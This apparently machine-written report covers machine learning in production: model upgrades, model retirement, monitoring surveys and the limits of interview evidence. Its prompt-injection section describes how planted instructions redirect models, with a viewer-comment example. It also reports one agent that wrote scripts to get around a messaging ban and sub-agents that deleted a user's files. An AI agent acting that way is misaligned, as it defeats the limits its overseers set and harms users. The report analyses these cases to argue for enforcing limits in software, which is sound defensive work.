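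The online shop shows how a better model can break a product. Its old model gets the details right in 90% of emails, and 99% of its records are in the exact format that the shop's software can read. The supplier releases a model that gets the details right in 94%. But in 20% of its replies, the new model adds a friendly sentence before the record, and the software rejects the whole reply. If the two kinds of error are independent, the results are:

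| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Details correct | 90% | 94% |
| Format readable | 99% | 80% |
| Both, so the refund goes through correctly | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| Failures per 1,000 emails | 109 | 248 |

A benchmark that ignores format would show a gain of four points, yet the shop's failures more than double. If employees spend five minutes on each rejected record, their work rises from 50 minutes a day to almost 17 hours. The shop first has to discover the problem, but it could then repair it with a few lines of code that discard anything outside the record. With that fix, the new model would be better than the old one.

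Something similar happens with real models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test questions. They sent each question to each model 50 times, because a model may answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

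GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 on 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. It did reliably better on about 34 of the prompts and reliably worse on 25. A product that depended on some of those 25 would have worked less well after the upgrade, despite the higher average score.

The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on the same prompts by 3.9 points under strict marking. When Xu and Wu marked more loosely, allowing small differences in format, the drop was only 0.04 points. So nearly all of the decline came from small differences in format, which a human reader might not notice but which would affect a program like the shop's.

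These shares are probably higher than they would be for a typical product. The researchers chose difficult benchmarks because questions that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. The shop's emails may be much easier. The researchers also kept the prompts the same, while a team could adapt its prompts to the new model.

*AI Assurance* (2026) notes that one question from a user can pass through separate prompts that check it for safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it and format the answer. A new model may interpret any of these prompts differently, so the team has to retest them all. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the developers of Tursio, a product built on OpenAI's models, found failures as they moved from one GPT version to the next. Those moves led them to build a standing set of tests for the next move.

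The shop can still run a fixed set of test prompts every night and compare the results without waiting for labels, because the correct answers are already known. By the formula used earlier for hand labelling, about 185 prompts would usually be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 90%. This would catch a change in the model, but not a change in what customers write.

### When the supplier retires the model

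Teams can often request a version of a model identified by its date, which protects them from some unannounced changes until the supplier withdraws that version. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these replacements came after the supplier had shut the model down.

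The study's data only partly support its summary's claim that those applications had already started failing. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed only 40% as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and most of the rest as tidying up. This suggests that roughly a third of all replacements were repairs after the shutdown. Many of the projects may have been hobbies with few users, although popular projects were just as late.

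Longer notice seems to help teams make replacements on time. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. The length of notice might not explain the whole difference, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have made teams plan ahead. In simple applications the typical replacement added only six lines of code, so a calendar reminder might have prevented many of the failures.

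About 8% of genuine replacements followed a fault that the application had hidden from its users, for example by returning an empty result. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every picture after its model became unavailable. A fallback like this is worse than an error message. Only 4.5% of programmers' messages describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or tests, so most teams may have switched models without measuring the effect, though some could have run tests without mentioning them.

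### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, somebody puts instructions into material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. Someone attacking the shop would only need to send an email. Engineers in the earlier studies often overlooked this kind of ordinary access.

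For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China. Only one raised prompt injection without being asked, and eight recognised that attacks of this general kind were possible. One developer had seen such an attack on an animated presenter that read viewers' comments aloud. A viewer told it in a comment to be a cat and meow 100 times, and it began to meow.

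The developers worried more about harmful or invented answers, which their users would see and complain about. Thirteen wrote their own safeguards by hand, and ten thought that platforms or other parties should take responsibility for some of the risk. Ten restricted their agents to fixed sequences of tasks because the models were unpredictable. That restriction also limits what an injected instruction can do, so some developers, like the small European companies described earlier, had a partial defence that they had adopted for another reason.

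This sample is a poor guide to large companies. Zhang and colleagues excluded people who built agents for an employer, and only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy. But the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, most of them at established companies, also put the quality of answers ahead of security. For security, they relied on limits they had placed on their agents for reliability. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three used sandboxes. One matched the agent's permissions to those of the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

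Security specialists take the threat more seriously. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for about 25%.

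OWASP says few successful attacks become public because teams work hard to prevent injection. That may be true of mature security teams, but it doesn't fit the developers who had never thought about the problem. The low count is as hard to interpret as the counts in the incident databases discussed earlier.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 cases of hidden instructions, or one in 78,000. Many weren't attempts to steal anything, and some people only wanted to protect their content or identify bots. On GitHub, hidden text addressed to AI came mainly from project owners directing their own agents. A filter that blocked all such text would therefore block a lot of legitimate instructions. The average rate is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular product, because an attacker who wants a refund will put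 the instructions in a message to the shop, not on a random web page.

OWASP advises assuming that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can then do. Suppose an attacker sends the shop 500 emails and 2% of them trick the model into approving a false refund. If the model can approve refunds of up to $2,000 each, the shop could lose $20,000. A filter that halves the success rate would cut the possible loss to $10,000. Requiring a person to approve any refund above $50 would cut it to $500, even if the model were just as easy to fool.

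Limits on what an agent may do have to be enforced in software, not only written in the prompt. One agent described to Lyu and colleagues spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on sending messages to everyone. In another case, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's files. Neither incident involved an attacker, and both show that a written instruction gives little protection. About 81% of survey respondents thought it effective to enforce serious restrictions outside the prompt, for example by giving an agent as few permissions as possible. Some teams still skipped such safeguards to avoid slowing their agents down.

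### Have stronger models loosened the limits?

Better models should allow longer tasks. In the earlier calculation, if success per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, an agent can take about 100 steps with the same overall chance of success as it had with ten. That removes one reason for a limit, but refunds still need to be restricted because a single successful attack or rare mistake can be expensive.

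Users of coding agents had begun to intervene less often before 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that the longest sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 in three months. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Session lengths grew smoothly across model releases, so growing trust or better working habits probably contributed.

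Anthropic argues that models could handle more independence than people give them. It compares sessions of about 42 minutes with an outside estimate that one of its models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. These figures measure different things, since an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for most products. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in people using it more freely.

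Companies seem to have moved more slowly in their production systems. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies from 0 to 5, each by its most independent use of agents in software production. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or tests checked the results before anything else depended on them.

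By November 2026, security testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses, used language models widely but still didn't let them work unsupervised. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed 159 testers who used such tools. In 93% of answers about finding weaknesses and choosing where to attack, testers reported using a model in at least about a quarter of cases, but in only 44% did they rate models able to do the job alone or with limited checking. These testers used the tools rather than building products, so their caution is only indirect evidence about the limits that product teams set.

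No study has repeated the 2025 question about steps with the same teams, and most of this evidence predates the strongest models of late 2026. The safest reading is that people gave coding agents more freedom, while companies kept checks on what reached production.

Those checks may be weakening without anyone deciding to remove them. In the early 2026 interviews, one engineer had submitted more than 100,000 lines of code in six months, none of it written by hand. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" on reading them. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, 15,000 lines would take 50 hours. Even if a company requires a person to approve every change, that person may not read much of the code at that volume.

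## How much can interviews and surveys establish?

Much of what outsiders know about machine learning in production comes from practitioners' statements, which are better evidence of practices and reasons than of rates or effects. When an engineer says that colleagues have started to give up on reading AI-written code, for example, outsiders learn something important, but not how many teams have stopped reading it.

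### What interviews are good for

Interviews can explain what a company's records only partly show. Anyone with access to a pipeline's code could count its hand-written rules, but an engineer had to explain that some remain because removing one might cause an unforeseen failure.

Interviews and surveys can also correct a misleading number. Articles often claim that 90% of models never reach production, which suggests that nine in ten projects fail. Shankar and colleagues call this figure misguided because engineers try many versions of a model and release only the best. Respondents to a survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues counted whole projects instead, and reported that on average about 45% had reached production.

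Open questions also let participants contradict the researchers. Shankar and colleagues expected software to do most of the work after release, but engineers described doing work manually. A multiple-choice survey based on the researchers' expectation might not have offered that manual work as an answer. Leest and colleagues brought a diagram of a machine-learning system and its surroundings to their focus groups. Participants kept bringing up the business results of the system's own actions, which the diagram lacked, so the researchers added them.

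### Why 18 interviews can be enough for themes

Researchers often justify a small sample by saying they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, describe an earlier study of 60 interviews that yielded 114 themes. The first six interviews contained 70% of the themes, and the first 12 contained 92%.

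Probability explains why this happens. If a share p of all engineers have had some experience, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen engineers has had it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a researcher interviews 18 engineers, the chance that at least one mentions a particular experience is almost 100% if half of all engineers have had it, 85% if a tenth have, and 17% if a hundredth have. Requiring two mentions before calling something a theme takes more interviews. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that 29 participants give an 80% chance of two mentions when a tenth of the population has had the experience, compared with 55% for 18 participants. These figures assume that the sample is random and that everyone who has had the experience mentions it, and interview studies rarely meet either condition.

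Shankar and colleagues judged that they had reached saturation by the 16th interview. They cite 12 to 30 participants as the usual range, particularly for uniform groups, but they deliberately recruited engineers from varied companies. Guest and colleagues mention a study in which fewer than 16 interviews were enough at each of four sites, but themes that ran across the sites took 20 to 40. The 18 interviews by Shankar and colleagues were therefore probably enough to identify broad themes, such as staged releases and alert fatigue, but not to show how banks differ from makers of self-driving cars. The list of bugs had not reached saturation either, since most bugs came up in only one interview.

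A sample of 18 is normal for this kind of research. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?*, found an average of 17.35 participants across 427 papers. They also examined how 14 of the papers justified their sample sizes. The reasoning varied widely and was often implicit.

Percentages need far more people than themes do. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

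1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Ten of the 18 engineers (56%) described staged deployment. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 79%. Engineers who didn't mention staged deployment may also use it.

### Do most teams monitor their models?

Surveys reach more people, but their percentages can be just as hard to interpret. In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77% of 91 practitioners said that they monitor their production systems. The same paper cites a survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues as finding that most production models have no monitoring. Zimelewicz and colleagues wrote "many" rather than "most", though their figures do point to a majority.

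| | Naveed and colleagues | Zimelewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do you monitor machine-learning systems? | What percentage of released projects have their models monitored? |
| Unit | People | Projects |
| Answers to this question | 91 | 160 of 188 respondents |
| Recruitment | Social media, LinkedIn messages and a paid panel | Partner companies and social media |
| Largest national group | Pakistan | Brazil |
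| Result | 77% said yes | About 42% of projects, on average |

The 42% is an estimate, because the results were published in bands. Of the respondents, 33% put the share of monitored projects below 20%, 21% put it at 20–40%, 19% at 40–60%, 8% at 60–80% and 19% at 80–100%. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of 42%. The average would be 32% if every answer were at the bottom of its band, and 52% if every answer were at the top. It also gives every respondent equal weight, whether they had worked on two projects or forty.

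Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two figures use different units. An engineer who monitors one project in four would answer "yes" to the first question and "25%" to the second. In the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, 67% of respondents gave a share of 20% or more, so they had presumably come across at least one monitored project. Some of the others may have too, since a share below 20% can still be above zero. Between 67% and 100% of respondents might therefore have answered "yes" to the first question, a range that includes 77%. If 77% of practitioners monitor about 55% of their models each, and the rest monitor none, monitoring covers about 42% of all models.

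The answer also depends on what counts as monitoring. The 77% includes 9% who relied on user feedback. Excluding them leaves 68%, and counting only automated and partly automated monitoring leaves 49%. Leest and colleagues cite another survey, in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only tools they had built themselves. Both 77% figures can be true, because a team with a home-made tool would be counted in each.

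Sampling error adds more uncertainty. For 77% of 91 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23/91), or about nine points, so the range is 68% to 86%. The formula again assumes a random sample, which neither survey had, and it can't correct for leaving out people who never saw the invitation. The first survey is also more recent. Zimelewicz and colleagues collected their answers in early 2022, and monitoring may have spread since then.

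Zimelewicz and colleagues report margins of about 0.2 points, while the formula gives about seven points for 160 answers. They used a computer to draw 1,000 new samples from the answers they already had. Their margins match the uncertainty in the average of those 1,000 samples. That uncertainty shrinks as the computer draws more samples, even if nobody else answers the survey.

Together, the surveys make it likely that most of the practitioners surveyed did some monitoring and that many released models had none. They don't establish the rate of monitoring across the industry.

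### Why surveys can't show that monitoring works

In the 2025 survey, about three-quarters of the people who monitored their live systems had encountered problems with them, compared with just under half of those who didn't. People who monitor see problems that others miss, and people who have had problems are more likely to start monitoring. Those who monitor may also run larger systems, where more can go wrong. A survey that reaches each person once can't separate these explanations, and the difference is no reason to conclude that monitoring causes failures.

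Another difficulty is that respondents answer from memory. The 44% who said that finding and fixing a problem takes one or two days were estimating from whichever incidents came to mind, and a two-week search is easier to remember than a one-hour repair.

People may also describe what they believe they should do rather than what they actually do. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in a related field that covers matters such as fairness and privacy. They found that people who recognised these values in principle didn't always give them priority in daily work. The same could easily be true of robustness, since few engineers would tell an interviewer that it doesn't matter.

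### Who takes part, and what they can say

Most of these studies recruited through the researchers' contacts, professional networks or online groups. People who join a Slack group about running models in production probably care more about monitoring than people who don't, so such samples are likely to make practice look better than it is. Volunteers may also have a grievance, which would make practice look worse. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without information about the people who didn't respond.

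Some countries dominate the samples. The 2025 survey's breakdown of respondents puts 78% of them in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, though its limitations section gives 85%. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included anyone from Asia. The samples are also uneven across sectors, as six of the seven focus groups came from banking, financial technology or online retail. They therefore provide little evidence about hospitals or factories.

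Companies also restrict what employees can reveal about failures. Shankar and colleagues made no audio or video recordings and removed identifying details from their transcripts. This probably made engineers more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their accounts against the actual incidents. In a focus group, participants may be reluctant to describe their own mistakes in front of colleagues.

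Many of the researchers also build tools. Shankar and colleagues wanted their interviews to help them develop better tools, and Leest and colleagues have proposed methods for tracing faults. Researchers who build tools have a reason to look for problems that software could solve and to pay less attention to those that need more staff or a different manager. The problems they report can still be real. Engineers have complained about useless alerts to several separate research teams, and that agreement is stronger evidence than a larger sample from any one team.

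Some interview findings go out of date faster than others. Lenders still have to wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay, so what practitioners said about late labels in 2022 probably still holds. What they said about tools, or about how carefully people review code, may be out of date within a year. Most of the interviews about attacks took place before companies began giving language models access to email and payments.

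### Checking the accounts against records

Companies already keep records that could test many of these accounts. An alert log would show how many drift alerts a team received and, if engineers noted what they did, how many led to a repair. Incident tickets would show who noticed a failure and how long the repair took.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% and 3.8% respectively. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference.

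The tickets also support engineers' statements in interviews that they restore service first and look for a proper repair later. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents the researchers studied in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers often went back to an earlier version instead.

The 11% figure is compatible with the complaints about constant false alarms, because the monitors the paper describes mostly look for failed requests, slow responses and similar faults, not drift. The figure also leaves out alerts that engineers have switched off, since those never become tickets.

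In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in one service that runs AI models, mostly language models. They combined tickets with engineers' written reviews and the service's logs. About 60% of the incidents were failures in the software that runs the models, such as requests that timed out. Monitoring detected about 74% of all the incidents, compared with 62% in the earlier study. This difference doesn't show that detection has improved, because the two studies cover different services and levels of severity.

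Incident records also have limits. About 74% of the 156 incidents produced web error code 500, which any monitor can count, but a silent failure leads to a ticket only if somebody notices it, so tickets undercount silent failures. Tickets also depend on what engineers write. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues counted the one that came first in the written summary. Confidentiality is a problem here too. Chen and colleagues report that generative-AI incidents took 72% longer to bring under control than others, but Microsoft's policy kept them from saying how many hours that was.

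Watching people work would help researchers study practices that leave no record, such as glancing at a dashboard and deciding to ignore it, but they seldom do this. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, only three involved watching people work and asking what they were doing, and two used controlled experiments. Interviewing the same people again would be an easier improvement. In one study from the review, the same 26 practitioners were interviewed in 2020 and 2023, which showed how their views had changed and ruled out a change in the sample as the explanation.

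Field trials are the best way to find out whether a method helps. The focus groups suggested that graphs of data dependencies help engineers trace faults. A company with 60 pipelines could test this by providing graphs for 30 of them, chosen at random, and comparing how long engineers took to trace faults with and without graphs over the next year. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that trials in live systems are still rare, and most of its evidence on generative AI came from industry publications and vendors' claims. NIST, the US standards agency, lists incident monitoring and field studies among the ways to track AI systems after release, but its own report on the obstacles to such monitoring relies on three practitioner workshops and a literature review.

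### What a lack of concern shows

Several of the engineers interviewed in 2021 and 2022 weren't worried about slow drift, and many practitioners in the security studies weren't worried about attacks. How much we can infer from this about the risks depends on whether they would have noticed the harm.

Suppose drift seriously harms either 10% or 40% of models, and a researcher interviews 20 teams with one model each. If teams always notice the harm, the chance that none of them mentions any is 12% at the lower rate and almost zero at the higher one, so silence would be strong evidence for the lower rate. If teams notice only a tenth of the harm, the chances are 82% and 44%, so silence would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. In the 2025 survey, 11% of respondents neither monitored their systems nor reported any problems. Some of them may have had excellent models, but their answers aren't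 enough to establish that.

Strong concern can be equally unreliable evidence. Organisations interviewed in 2020 feared poisoning most, possibly because of one famous chatbot. Their fear is a reason to investigate poisoning, but it doesn't show how often poisoning happens.

### What a method's absence shows

Nobody in the focus groups used causal graphs or scenario models in production. Leest and colleagues say this doesn't invalidate the research behind those methods, though they call the capabilities "largely aspirational". Teams may not have heard of a method or may lack the data or staff it needs. Naveed and colleagues asked why practitioners still struggle with drift when so many tools for it exist, and said they couldn't tell from their survey whether the reason was lack of awareness, immature tools or cost.

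Practitioners can report how well a method works only if they have tried it. Meta's engineers silenced their missing-data alerts after using them, which is evidence against those alerts in that setting. A team that has never tried a causal graph has no results to report, so the fact that it doesn't use one is not evidence against the method. Practitioners weren't using GATE either before it was built, and it later predicted failures at Meta.

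Teams may leave a method unused because it is impractical, not only because researchers communicated it poorly. If a method needs a complete map of a system that changes every week, few teams will be able to keep it working, however well it performs in a paper. Interviews are a good way to discover such obstacles. To learn whether the method is worth the trouble, someone has to help a few teams install it and measure the results.
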